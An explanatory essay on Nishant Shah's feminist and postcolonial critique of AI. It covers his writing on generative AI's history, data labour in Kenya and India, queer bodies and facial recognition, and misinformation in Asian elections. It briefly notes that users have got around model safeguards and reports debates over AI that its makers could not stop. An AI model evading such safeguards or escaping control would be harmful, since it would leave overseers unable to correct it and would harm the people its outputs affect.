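# Nishant Shah on AI ethics and governance from the Global South

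## Who is Nishant Shah, and what does a decolonial critique of AI claim?

Nishant Shah is an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who studies digital cultures, or how digital technologies and social life shape each other. Since 2018 he has argued in talks, papers and newspaper columns that Silicon Valley sets the terms on which people describe, build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He says these terms hide much of the labour and inequality behind AI and make one commercial version of the technology look like the only possible one. His arguments are close to what scholars call decolonial critique, which traces present inequalities in technology back to colonial rule, but it is not obvious how closely Shah himself aligns with it.

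Shah trained mostly in the humanities. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's staff profile, *SHAH, Nishant*, lists a first degree in English and computer science, master's degrees in women's studies and in English literature (specialising in postcolonial theory), and a doctorate in cultural studies. He co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bangalore, and directed its research from 2009 to 2014. He then held a chair in digital media at Leuphana University in Germany. At ArtEZ University of the Arts in the Netherlands, he was dean of the graduate school from 2016 and director of research from 2020 to 2022. He has been a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society since 2020. Since 2023 he has directed the Digital Narratives Studio in Hong Kong, which runs research and workshops on the stories people tell about technology.

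Much of his work happens outside universities. He advises CREA, a feminist human rights organisation, and has worked with Hivos, a Dutch social justice organisation, since 2009. He has also advised the Feminist Internet Research Network since it began in 2018. The network brings together researchers and activists, mostly from poorer countries, to study technology and violence against women and queer people.

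These ties shape the evidence he offers. *Doing things otherwise* (Shah, 2025) draws on workshops, the experience of the network's partners and feminist theory, with hardly any measurement. Shah discloses an honorarium from the network. He also declines to describe the partners' projects one by one because he believes he should not speak for them. That choice is principled, but it means readers get the lessons without the full case records and have to check them in the partners' own publications.

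### An internet from India

Shah developed his way of thinking about technology and place before ChatGPT. In *Overload, Creep, Excess* (2022), Shah, Rajadhyaksha and Hasan wrote three linked essays on the history of digital government in India. They had come together in 2010, a year after the Indian government announced Aadhaar, a programme to give every resident an identity number tied to biometric data. They spent three years on field research in seven Indian states.

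When Shah and his co-authors told people that their book was about the internet, listeners often corrected this to "the internet in India". The authors resist the correction because it implies that the internet has a normal form somewhere else and that India is an exception to it. They don't claim to offer a universal theory either. They describe their subject as "An Internet from India, but not necessarily in India". They study the internet from India and expect some of what they see to appear elsewhere. They add that some of it appeared in India first because the country's networks are so large.

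The essays put this into practice. Nafis Aziz Hasan describes how, after land records were moved into databases, farmers had to correct errors in their own entries while their claims on the state stalled. Ashish Rajadhyaksha traces how officials presented Aadhaar as voluntary and unconnected with citizenship, and concludes that they had always meant it to work alongside a compulsory population register. Shah writes about people who live inside a constant flow of information. He coins "youser" for a person fused with their data, whom institutions can recognise only through a screen or database.

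Two of the book's positions bear directly on what Shah later wrote about AI, though neither concerns chatbots. The authors complain that people usually explain the internet "in terms set by the technology", and that its critics do the same. They propose starting instead from the body, bureaucracy and citizenship, among other things. They also object that scholars of digital culture criticise large technology companies but forget that the state is a technology power too. Shah's criticism is therefore not limited to Silicon Valley.

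The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun notes in the foreword that, in a 2018 dissent, Justice Chandrachud of India's Supreme Court cited Shah's earlier writing on how the Aadhaar programme confuses identity with identification. The argument about place has been less well understood. The Asian Review of Books called *Overload, Creep, Excess* a history and critique of how India uses digital technology to manipulate its citizens, which is more or less the reading the authors had tried to prevent.

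### What the critique claims

The Global South is a loose name for formerly colonised and poorer countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. In AI, these countries often depend on technology built elsewhere. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, observe that Western companies hold most of the money, chips and data needed to develop large models. A health ministry in Nairobi that wants a language model will therefore usually rent or download one.

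The term "Global South" has its critics, and China is hard to classify under it. Muldoon and Wu report the view of Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two theorists of data and capitalism, that technology elites in both the United States and China profit from the new data economy, so the division between North and South matters less than it did. Some writers prefer "majority world", Bangladeshi photojournalist Shahidul Alam's phrase for the countries where most people live. Shah uses "Majority Worlds" in the 2025 paper and "Global South" in his profile at the Berkman Klein Center.

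The decolonial critique takes its name and its historical claim from the idea of coloniality, meaning the patterns of domination in work, culture and what counts as knowledge that persisted after colonies became independent. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano described these patterns as a "colonial matrix of power" with four domains: the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. A standard example in AI is the labelling of training data, which companies often outsource to low-paid workers in the majority world, while the profits from the finished system go to firms in the West.

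From this starting point Muldoon and Wu make three claims about AI:

- The supply chain of AI rests on economic and political imbalances that colonial rule left behind.
- Companies keep the stable, well-paid jobs in Western technology hubs and send the precarious and sometimes dangerous ones to the majority world.
- Developers present their systems as universal and objective, although the values and knowledge in them are largely Western, and this pushes other ways of knowing aside.

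The claim about jobs is the easiest to test, since contracts and pay records can show where the labelling work goes and how much it pays. It is harder to show that the pattern continues colonialism and isn't just the ordinary search for cheap labour. Muldoon and Wu argue that European colonisers claimed authority over science and administration while expecting colonised people to supply labour, a division they also see in the AI industry.

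Decolonial critics try to expose such patterns and undo them. A decolonial critic of software that sorts photographs of people would ask who chose the categories, who labelled the pictures and for what pay, and whether the people in the photographs could refuse the system or build a different one. Postcolonial critique is an older, related tradition that grew largely out of the study of literature and history. It is mainly concerned with how colonial ways of describing people persist. A postcolonial critic of a chatbot would ask whose accounts of, say, rural India fill the training text, and so whose India the chatbot describes. The two traditions overlap considerably and differ mainly in origin. The decolonial school in Muldoon and Wu's account comes from Latin America, while many of the best-known postcolonial theorists have roots in South Asia and the Middle East.

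The idea of situated knowledge comes from feminist theory. Donna Haraway, an American historian of science, set it out in a 1988 essay, "Situated Knowledges". Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from some body in some social position, and called the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". Haraway wanted a better kind of objectivity, in which people say where they stand and answer for what they can and cannot see from there. She was not arguing that every opinion is as good as any other.

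Shah applies the idea to AI, and one of his examples shows why position matters. A venue owner may see facial recognition as a convenience, but queer practitioners in the network's discussions saw it as a tool for outing people. They proposed that merely being present in a place should never count as consent to a scan. An engineer who asked only whether the system was accurate would miss the danger of outing people, which greater accuracy would make worse.

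AI ethics, AI safety and AI governance are related but distinct fields. AI ethics is the study of how people should build and use AI, and who gains or suffers when they do. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including through misuse or loss of human control. AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and company rules that determine how people build and use AI. Shah's Chinese University of Hong Kong profile lists AI ethics among his interests, along with gender justice and digital infrastructure, but does not mention safety.

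### Which label fits

Shah calls himself "a feminist, humanist, and technologist" in his Berkman Klein Center profile, and the same three words recur in biographies elsewhere. He has used several other names for his method. In the abstract of *A.I. for survival*, a talk at Webstock, a web conference in New Zealand, Shah (2018) promised "a feminist and person-of-colour critique" of the myths around AI. An undated abstract from Khoj Studios, an arts organisation in New Delhi, repeats most of that text nearly word for word but calls the method "a feminist and postcolonial critique". The most likely explanation is that Shah fitted the label to the audience, since "person of colour" is a term from countries with white majorities and would be an odd one to use in Delhi. If so, the labels are less precise than they look, and little can be inferred from any one of them.

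Shah uses the word "decolonial" twice in the argument of his 2025 paper, both times in a list with "feminist" and "critical", for approaches he regards as allies. He describes his own perspective in the paper as feminist and queer. His Hong Kong and Berkman Klein profiles do not use the word "decolonial".

The decolonial label still arguably fits him. In the same paper, he objects that researchers turn the harms of AI into categories such as "bias" or "risk", which detaches them from the histories of colonialism, racial capitalism and patriarchy that produced them. This is close to the central complaint of decolonial critique. His focus on gender and sexuality also fits, since they make up one of Quijano's four domains.

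Shah's reference list, however, includes Haraway, the poet and essayist Audre Lorde, and two leading postcolonial feminists, Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak and Chandra Talpade Mohanty. It doesn't include Quijano or Walter Mignolo, the writers on whom Muldoon and Wu build. "Feminist and postcolonial", Shah's own phrase, is therefore the more exact description, and it matches his training. "Decolonial" is fair as a name for the wider family of arguments to which his belong, as long as it isn't taken to mean that he has joined a particular school.

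### The written record

Shah's work on AI appears in several kinds of publication, which do not carry equal weight. His talks are the least documented. The organisers' page for the 2018 Webstock talk, where he introduced the phrase "extinction impulse", has only a one-paragraph abstract. The Khoj Studios page is similar, and it describes Shah as dean of the ArtEZ graduate school, which places the talk between 2016 and 2020. Abstracts this short state a thesis but leave out the examples and reasoning a speaker would use to defend it.

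The earliest of the longer texts is *Overload, Creep, Excess* (2022), which the publisher distributes free. A chapter on AI and queer bodies, "I Spy, with my little AI", and a co-written report on human-centred AI followed in 2023. The most developed arguments are in two journal papers, both available in full. *The unbearable oldness of generative artificial intelligence* (Shah, 2024) places ChatGPT in the longer history of computing, and the October 2025 paper discusses harm and who gets to define it. "What is a digital author?" (February 2026) examines authorship now that generative AI systems can produce text, images or other material from patterns learned in data.

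Shah's newspaper columns are the most topical but least detailed part of the record. In January 2025 he wrote in *The Indian Express* about Meta's decision to drop fact-checking, and in January 2026 about imagining other kinds of AI. His May 2026 column discussed Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The Berkman Klein Center's *Message from Claude Mythos* (2026) summarises that column, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong reproduces the closing paragraphs and links to the full text.

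The dates in Shah's citations are also worth checking. The reference list of the 2025 paper dates his article on ChatGPT to 2018 instead of 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

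## What does Shah think is wrong with the way AI and its risks are described?

In 2018 Shah criticised a habit of mind in the way people design, sell and imagine AI. In 2024 he criticised the belief that generative AI has no precedent, and in 2026 the belief that the AI now on sale is the only kind possible. Each time, he worried that such descriptions leave most people out of decisions about the technology.

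### The extinction impulse

In the abstract of his Webstock talk, Shah gives the name "extinction impulse" to something he sees throughout the rush towards AI. He finds it in four places:

- how people frame the problems that they want design to solve
- how they conceive of users
- how they buy into the promise of AI
- how they imagine that more AI will answer their worries about AI

Shah is describing a tendency in human thinking, which he contrasts with building "worlds that are made for survival". He is not claiming here that AI might kill everyone, and readers can accept his point whether or not they think AI could threaten the species.

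The abstract doesn't explain what is dying out. It most likely means some people and ways of living, which are overlooked when a small group designs for everyone else. Shah's examples elsewhere fit that reading. In a 2018 column for The Indian Express, he recalled that image-recognition software had tagged non-white faces as animals and had helped authorities pick protesters out of crowds, and that voice assistants struggled with non-standard accents. He praised Prime Minister Narendra Modi for saying that human intention would determine what AI does, then asked why India had no public process for acting on the idea.

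For the later talk at Khoj Studios, Shah made the phrase plural and shortened the fourth item to "how we imagine it". The shorter version is weaker because the first three items would fit almost any heavily marketed product, while the belief that AI will fix AI is specific enough to check against what people propose.

### The pause letter

Shah's 2024 paper, *The unbearable oldness of generative artificial intelligence*, does not use the phrase. It starts from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months.

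Shah reads the letter calling for a pause as a prophecy, in which "tech luminaries" foresaw an AI that nobody could govern. He thinks their call made the technology seem even more "unprecedented and unknowable". He wants to avoid "buying into the dystopic rhetoric" that AI's problems have no history, but he still calls the anxiety about deepfakes and fabricated evidence "rightfully present".

This is only partly fair to the letter. The Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories did write of an "out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could reliably control. But they also asked for new regulators, outside audits, legal liability for harm and ways of tracing where content came from, which suggests they thought AI could be governed. They said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is close to Shah's own view. They listed propaganda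 and lost jobs before loss of control among their worries.

Shah discusses the letter in one paragraph and doesn't quote it. He says that a policy paper, "Policymaking in the Pause", informed the letter, but the institute dates that paper three weeks after it. "Tech luminaries" is also a loose description of the signatories, who included academics such as Yoshua Bengio. Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

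The letter offers some evidence for one of Shah's points, his 2018 remark about answering AI with more AI. Although the signatories mainly wanted less AI, they also wanted developers to refocus their research on making existing systems safer and more accurate, and public money for technical safety work.

### Stories that software can rearrange

Shah counters the claim of novelty with two histories. The first is about narrative, which he treats as the basic structure people use to make, store and remember meaning. In 1979 the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard argued that computers were changing what counts as knowledge. Anything that couldn't be translated into digital form would no longer count as knowledge, and the rest would become a commodity valued for its usefulness. Twenty years later the media theorist Lev Manovich argued that the database had replaced the story as the typical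 form of the age. A database holds its items in no fixed order, so users can draw many stories from it, or none.

Shah also goes back to two inventors, Vannevar Bush and Ted Nelson. Bush, an American engineer, imagined a machine for searching large collections, where the meaning would lie in the trails a reader made between documents. In 1965 Nelson, who coined "hypertext", proposed a system of lists in which a writer could link two entries however far apart they were.

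Shah says that Bush, Nelson, Lyotard and Manovich all worried that someone could manipulate a narrative without the reader noticing. This fits Lyotard and Manovich better than Bush and Nelson, who by Shah's own account proposed trails and links as tools for coping with too much information.

Shah takes the paper's two main terms, fact and fidelity, from this history. For Shah, a narrative has fact when a reader can check its source and the conditions in which it was made. It has fidelity when its parts are in the order its author approved. Neither term means truth, so a signed newspaper column full of lies has both, because a reader can trace it to its author, compare it with the published version and show that it is false.

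Shah argues that digital systems can't guarantee either, since software can alter and reorder a text without leaving a visible trace. The distinction between fidelity and truth is useful, but he does not keep to it. Soon afterwards he writes that chatbot narratives have "no fidelity with an external referent", where fidelity means matching the world and so is close to truth.

### Two computers

The second history compares two designs for a stored-program computer, a machine that keeps its instructions in memory as numbers, alongside its data. In Shah's account, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to keep the original instructions fixed, so that there would always be a first version to check later results against. Alan Turing treated instructions as another kind of data, so his machine could reorder them, modify them and construct new ones. It could also store a procedure once and reuse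 it whenever a program needed it.

Shah thinks Turing's model reaches its full potential in ChatGPT. The chatbot seems to become whatever the prompt asks for, and it rearranges existing material without a fixed original.

Shah wrongly dates Turing's and von Neumann's work on these machines to the 1930s, and cites Turing's proposal as 1935 and von Neumann's report as 1954. Both documents circulated in 1945, according to the timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. Carpenter and Doran (2014), in *Turing's Zeitgeist*, add that Turing had read von Neumann's report before finishing his proposal at the end of that year, so the two designs were not independent. Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, though, credit Turing with setting out the underlying idea in 1936, and both men with developing it much further in 1945.

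A history that begins in 1945 is still long enough for Shah's purpose, but the slip is awkward in a paper that defines fact as the ability to check where a text came from.

Shah's contrast between the two designs is better supported than the dates. Carpenter and Doran list the subroutine stack and the treatment of programs as data among the ideas they found in Turing's proposal but not in von Neumann's report. The link Shah draws from Turing's design to ChatGPT is weaker. In computing, a stack stores items so that the last one in is the first one out, which lets a program resume where it left off after running a smaller program inside it. Shah uses the stack to represent a system that treats past solutions as "sacrosanct and unquestionable truths", despite having just stressed that Turing's instructions could be changed. The description also doesn't fit language models, which calculate each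 next word from numerical weights acquired in training rather than looking up stored solutions. The link works as an analogy, and Shah's argument is easier to defend if read that way.

### An old problem that ends in a rupture

Shah closes the paper with three "critical turns":

1. Narratives produced by generative AI are not old narratives in a new format. They mark an "ontological rupture", meaning a break in what a narrative is.
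2. The technology no longer extends older ways of making narratives, because it rewrites the principles that held them together.
3. Probability and verification replace cause and truth. An answer passes because it is a likely sequence of words, whether or not anything in the world makes it so.

This is a strange conclusion for a paper about oldness, but Shah can be partly defended. He writes that the anxiety about computed information has "leapfrogged" from one technology to the next until ChatGPT made it urgent, and a slow build-up can end in a real break. On that reading, he objects to people who announce something new and leave out how it came about.

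This defence weakens part of his case against the letter, because he says that with generative AI the tool is itself computable "for the first time". So he too thinks something unprecedented has happened. He differs from the signatories mainly in locating the change in what happens to meaning rather than in what the systems can do. Also, an old problem can still be dangerous. Forgery is ancient, but a machine that lets anyone forge easily may still call for new rules.

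### One wrong answer, read twice

Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal against an error in her land record. It replies, confidently and grammatically, that she has ninety days, and it cites a section of the law. The section is about something else and the real limit is sixty days, so she misses the deadline.

Someone who sees generative AI as a new danger would say that a powerful system has behaved in a way its makers did not intend or foresee. Their remedy would be a more accurate model, stricter testing before release and perhaps a pause while developers work out how to do both.

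Shah would first point out that the answer's number and citation may echo unrelated texts and be connected only by fitting into a plausible sentence. The answer lacks fact because the farmer can't trace it to a source, and it lacks fidelity because there is no approved original to compare it with. It still has "the assurance of an answer". Shah would also notice that people supply the text the company harvests and type the prompts, while software does the interpreting in between.

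His reading includes a problem that the first one leaves out. A more accurate model would get fewer deadlines wrong, but the farmer would still not know which answers to trust, and the land office would still not have to honour any of them. He has less to offer on remedies. He asks for new definitions and "new cultural and linguistic models", whereas the signatories of the pause letter asked for provenance systems, which would supply some of what he calls fact. The need for checking has grown since. Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* (2026) identifies verification as the new bottleneck and warns that India is scaling up AI faster than the country can check it.

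### The technical claims in 2026

Shah's account depends on several claims about how ChatGPT works, some of which have held up better than others. The boldest, that there is "no meaning" in anything it produces, is still disputed. Lim (2026), in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares*, holds a similar view and warns that treating AI as humanlike endangers vulnerable people. By contrast, The India Forum's *When Machines Imagine* credits models with the ability to "represent and generalise concepts".

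Shah's own argument for the claim is thin. He points out that the system predicts the next best option, which describes how it produces text but not what it has to compute internally to predict well. Whether the result amounts to meaning depends on how meaning is defined, and he doesn't define it.

He also writes that there is "no possibility of it expressing a lack of knowledge". This is false as stated, because chatbots can say that they don't know, and current ones often do. He would be right to say that they still give some wrong answers in the same tone as right ones, so fluency is little evidence that a reply is reliable.

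"Narrow AI", the usual term for a system built for one kind of task, is the least accurate description. A single model can now write software, draft legal documents and search code for security flaws. In 2024, Shah's own examples already ranged from university admission tests to riddles and legal analysis. In *Now, only damage control is possible* (The Indian Express, May 2026), he called Anthropic's Claude Mythos "the nuclear version of generative AI", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine that merely reshuffles sentences.

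Shah's last technical claim is that limits on such a system do not really work, because it has already computed and stored the harmful answers and only hides them. Shah is wrong about the mechanism, since a model does not store finished answers, but partly right about the conclusion. Safeguards reduce harmful output, but determined users have repeatedly found ways around them.

### One expression of the technology

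Shah's January 2026 column is about the future people expect from AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *In the new year, let us imagine new ways to approach AI* quotes its subheading and one sentence. According to the subheading, the AI on offer is not the technology's "natural" state but "merely one expression" of it, shaped by "extractive, profit-driven oligarchies". Newspaper editors often write subheadings, so that wording may not be Shah's. In the quoted sentence, he calls for a "collective reimagination of the future", through which people could hold governments, companies, universities and themselves responsible for making "other AIs" possible. The column returns to his 2018 complaint about myths that people take as natural.

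This is plausible as a claim about ownership, price and purpose. Companies decided to sell general-purpose chatbots by subscription, and other institutions could decide otherwise. It is harder to reconcile with the 2024 paper, where Shah traced the chatbot's errors to an architecture that goes back to Turing. If he was right about that, a chatbot built by a public library or a farmers' cooperative would also make up deadlines. "Other AIs" would mainly help with faults that come from who owns the technology, rather than from the technique itself.

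### Does talk of catastrophe get in the way?

The most serious objection to Shah's criticism of doom rhetoric is that a danger can be real even when people talk about it in a self-serving way, and several Indian writers have strengthened this objection. Samrat X and Sharma wrote *The men building AI want us to fear it* (2026) after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX then backed calls to slow down. Samrat X and Sharma think these executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill everyone: "The two are not mutually exclusive." They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who thought a 10 percent chance of extinction "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody really knows how to make one.

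Ajay Kumar's *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026), whose title invokes Gandhi's principle of non-violence, is closer to Shah's own concerns. Kumar names two risks, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and its concentration in the United States and China, and argues that those who bear the consequences must have a voice. In *AI is the surest way to a global catastrophe* (2026), Ramani, a former research director of HP Labs India, considers AI more likely to lead to disaster than anything else people have invented. These writers are all counterexamples to the view that extinction is a Silicon Valley preoccupation.

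Other writers doubt the danger itself. Hindustan Times' *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* (2026) argues that the real threat is corporate recklessness rather than a hypothetical superintelligence, and recommends making companies liable for their products. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor calls AI a "normal technology" that will change industries gradually, as electricity did, and points to the continuing demand for radiologists. But slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence about what the most capable systems could do.

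In *Protecting the individual from the AI* (The New Indian Express, 2024), Shah argued that the idea of AI as too large to influence breeds "doom, gloom, and despair" and convinces people that their future belongs to "the select few" who can control it. Critics of doom rhetoric often say that it distracts from present harm, but Shah is more worried that it makes people give up.

The evidence for this is mixed. Kumar starts from extinction but ends by demanding a larger role for India, not by surrendering. Business Standard's *No fear of the future* (2026) complains that the people who know AI best fear it most while "the rest of us don't", so despair may be less common than Shah supposed. His claim about who gets heard is better supported. Coxon had worked inside two leading companies, and their chief executives turned the warning into a worldwide debate. On distraction, the pause letter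 shows that one document can cover both kinds of harm, but not where public attention or money went afterwards.

The objection applies most strongly to Shah's *Stories We Tell*, a talk on generative AI that survives as an abstract. In it, he proposes that the anxiety around generative AI can be "dismantled by reframing Generative AI as a story-telling machine". Dismantling that anxiety would be a mistake if some of it is a response to a real danger.

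Shah gives a better reply in his newspaper columns. In The New Indian Express he granted that AI systems can be hard to understand or control, but said this was no reason to "give up on aligning it" with human values. In May 2026 he went further, writing in The Indian Express that technologies "can be dangerous in their very existence", before anyone deploys them. By then he wanted AI to slow down. He compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon because it changes "the conditions of security, vulnerability, trust, and power", not because it will destroy the world tomorrow.

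Shah can therefore answer the charge of complacency by saying that he takes grave danger seriously and objects only to treating it as a single future event, separate from how companies build and sell AI now. But this reply does not address Coxon's and Kumar's main fear, because an AI that its own makers could not stop would be dangerous no matter who owned it or how people had described it.

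## Whose labour, knowledge and lives does Shah want AI ethics to count?

Shah complains that most people have no say in how AI is described or built. His July 2024 talk to media students at the Salzburg Academy on Media & Global Change in Austria suggests whom he means. According to Jura's *Generative AI and the Anxiety of Change*, he said that the West has traditionally driven innovation, while places such as Asia, South Africa and Latin America have served as testing grounds or sources of labour. He thought this might be changing.

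He also warned the students that people in Asia do not share a single experience of digital technology. They use the internet in very different ways, and he wanted researchers to study those differences without a Euro-American frame. A study of how far Indonesia lags behind the United States in adopting chatbots would keep that frame, because it would treat American use as the standard.

### The same anxieties everywhere?

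In the same talk Shah said that "the anxieties that we have around generative AI are all the same". This seems to contradict his warning about Asia, but he may have meant that the anxieties have a common source, since a few companies sell much the same products everywhere. He told the students that a search engine offers several sources to explore, whereas a chatbot tends to give one answer and may hide the rest. That change affects people in both Hong Kong and Germany, but what they could lose from it depends on where they live.

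Even so, "all the same" is too strong. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a survey in which 83 percent of respondents in China and 80 percent in Indonesia thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States. A gap that wide suggests that the mood varies a good deal between countries, as Shah's own remarks about Asia imply. The survey doesn't refute him, though, because people can expect benefits and still be anxious.

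### What the labour pays

Shah suggested that the students ask "where are those different kinds of labor practices?" His remarks on labour are brief, and the evidence on data work (the labelling, checking and moderating that AI systems depend on) comes from other people.

The best-known case is in Kenya. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine reported on workers in Nairobi who labelled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to help OpenAI make ChatGPT less toxic. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts with their employer, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour, so the workers received roughly 11 to 16 percent of what the client paid. Sama replied that the rate also covered overheads, benefits and supervisors. The pay was close to the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, then $1.52 an hour, but the labellers' work included reading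 accounts of child abuse.

*The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a doctor had assessed 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya and found severe post-traumatic stress in 81 percent of them. The moderators were taking part in a lawsuit over their work, so they were not a random sample, and the figure may not hold across the industry.

Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average, over forty times the top rate in Perrigo's report. The jobs require different skills, but the gap in pay fits Muldoon and Wu's claim that the industry sends its worst jobs to poorer countries.

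Karya, a non-profit in Bangalore, is one answer to Shah's question about different labour practices. Perrigo reported later in 2023 that Karya paid Indian villagers about $5 an hour, nearly twenty times the national minimum wage, to record speech in languages such as Kannada. It also pays them royalties when it resells the recordings. Karya caps what each person can earn so that more people can take part, which makes the pay more of a windfall than a regular income.

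### Dirty bodies and clean machines

Shah's chapter "I spy, with my little AI", in *Queer Reflections on AI*, edited by Klipphahn-Karge, Koster and Morais dos Santos Bruss, is about the harm in what people come to believe about queer bodies when software sorts them. This harm is harder to measure than low pay.

The chapter starts with a 2017 experiment at Stanford University. Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang trained software on 35,326 photographs from an American dating site and announced that it could tell gay people from straight people more accurately than human judges. Shown one gay man and one straight man, the software picked correctly 81 percent of the time, against 61 percent for people. Shah misstates the result when he writes that it was "81% of the time more effective" than human judges. Choosing between two faces is also much easier than finding gay men in a crowd, where most people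 are straight and the software would flag many of them by mistake.

Gay rights groups called the study junk science, and other researchers compared it to physiognomy, the old attempt to read character from faces. Shah agrees, but thinks these critics mostly discussed queerness as a fact that software might detect, rightly or wrongly. He argues that detection helps shape what people take queerness to be. Software that outs people takes away their choice of whom to tell and when. It also treats their identity as something hidden and suspect, which is roughly what Shah means by making queer bodies "dirty".

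Governments and companies present AI as clean, meaning reliable, neutral and beyond corruption. Shah argues that they can keep up this image only by attributing the dirt to someone else. When a body doesn't fit the software's categories, people blame the body. He cites Uber's face check, which locked out trans drivers whose appearance had changed, and airport scanners that single out trans travellers for extra searches. In both cases, the person has to explain themselves, and people still see the technology as clean.

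His monkeypox example is weaker. In 2022 Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, sent users in Europe warnings about the virus. Shah sees this as a feedback loop in which AI marks queer men as high-risk, researchers then study them most, and the results make monkeypox look like a gay disease. But nobody needed AI to identify Grindr's users, because they had already joined a gay dating app. Stigma was a real danger, but so was failing to warn the people most at risk, and Grindr's warning reached them. In a 2022 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Thornhill and colleagues found that 98 percent of 528 patients in 16 countries were gay or bisexual men.

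The chapter's boldest claim is that AI can look clean only if queerness is dirty. Shah's examples don't establish this, because Uber's drivers would have had the same trouble if the designers had never thought about trans people.

Shah does not think the remedy is to collect more data about queer people, because a fuller data set would make them easier to track. He proposes three changes to how AI works:

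- Networks should value information because many people made it together, not because a well-connected source spread it.
- A system that meets an empty data set should stop making decisions.
- Developers should give up strict fidelity to the data in favour of "promiscuous" systems, which forget, vary and make unexpected connections.

Shah consulted his online sources in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Chatbots now do much of what the third proposal recommends, and his 2024 paper criticises them for it. The proposal about empty data sets has become more useful, because chatbots so often do the reverse.

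### Filling in what is missing

Shah returned to missing data in his February 2026 paper on authorship. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of the paper, *What is a digital author?*, quotes him as writing that with generative AI, "a missing data set is not a deterrent to the production of meaning". Developers train these systems to use patterns in similar material to predict what the missing data might be.

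Shah concludes that generative AI changes the "author function" into one defined by concealment, which probably means that the finished text hides the gap it covers. The term "author function" comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that an author's name groups texts together, guides how readers interpret them and identifies someone who can answer for them. In the Digital Narratives Studio's *An Anxious Encounter*, the researcher Ruiwen Zhou draws on Foucault to argue that how a text circulates matters more than who really wrote it.

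In a hypothetical mountain village of four hundred people, grazing rights pass from mother to daughter. Nobody has written the custom down, and the village appears online only in a census table and a traveller's blog. An aid worker compiling a land register asks a chatbot who inherits the rights. Its training data contains almost nothing about the village but plenty about the surrounding valleys, where sons inherit, so it answers "sons". The aid worker enters the men's names. A few years later the register is used as training data, and the next chatbot's wrong answer has a document to support it. A library catalogue would have returned nothing, so the aid worker would have had to go and ask.

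Guessing is acceptable if the guess is labelled. Statisticians often fill gaps using similar cases, but they label the result an estimate. A chatbot would meet much of Shah's concern by labelling its answer as a guess based on the neighbouring valleys. Refusing to guess at all could also leave speakers of a small language with no translation, when they may prefer a rough one.

Being absent from the data can also protect people. A gay man in a country that prosecutes gay men has good reason to stay out of every database. Shah's chapter is mainly about people whom records can endanger, and his suspicion of data collection suits them better than it suits the women in the village, who lose their rights because nobody recorded them. Those women need records that they control.

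### Elections in nine countries

In *The Making of Misinformed Choice* (2024), Shah and Anushree Majumdar, a former journalist who works at his studio, asked how local conditions shape the effects of digital technology on elections. Their report covers the Philippines, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Pakistan, India, Taiwan, Japan, Malaysia and Thailand, all of which had held important elections since 2020. They used existing research, news coverage, interviews and a workshop with experts. The team presented its framework for criticism at the workshop before finishing the work, according to *Disinformation in Asia*, an account of the event by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that commissioned the report.

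Shah and Majumdar's main claim is that voters suffer from too much information rather than too little. They call the result "misinformed choice", in which a voter acts on falsehoods while sincerely believing the decision is rational and well supported. This differs from ordinary ignorance because a person who feels informed has no reason to look further.

They explain how it happens by dividing what voters need into a "stack" of seven layers, which include seeing oneself as a voter, knowing the range of candidates, being able to check claims and trusting the result. False information in one layer can cause harm in another. For instance, if a campaign hides how varied the candidates are, some citizens may conclude that nobody represents them and stop thinking of themselves as voters. A fact-checker who looks only at the layer where the harm appears won't find its cause.

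The Philippines shows how checking can go wrong. Before the May 2022 election, video bloggers on YouTube and TikTok helped recast the dictatorship of Ferdinand Marcos Sr. as a time of prosperity, which benefited his son, who won the presidency. Shah and Majumdar describe such campaigns as webs of content in which one false item appears to confirm another. A careful voter who looked for a second source could easily find one that repeated the same falsehood.

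For this reason, Shah and Majumdar refuse to describe such voters as gullible or lazy. They argue that fact-checking based on long written texts works badly in societies where people rely more on speech, images and the judgement of their community. Some Philippine fact-checkers have adapted by translating their work into Bisaya and Ilokano and by using comics, podcasts and videos. Shah and Majumdar want responses that work at several layers at once and last longer than a single campaign.

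Interviews and press coverage can show that disinformation campaigns exist and how they work, but not how many votes they changed. Shah and Majumdar also say that misinformed choice can raise turnout while making results less meaningful, but establishing this would take survey or voting data. Their emphasis on information overload is hard to reconcile with some of their other findings. They report that nearly all the countries they studied shut down, delete or censor online information, and that some groups, such as women, may get no access to it, which leaves those voters with too little information. The overload account probably fits people with cheap, constant internet access best.

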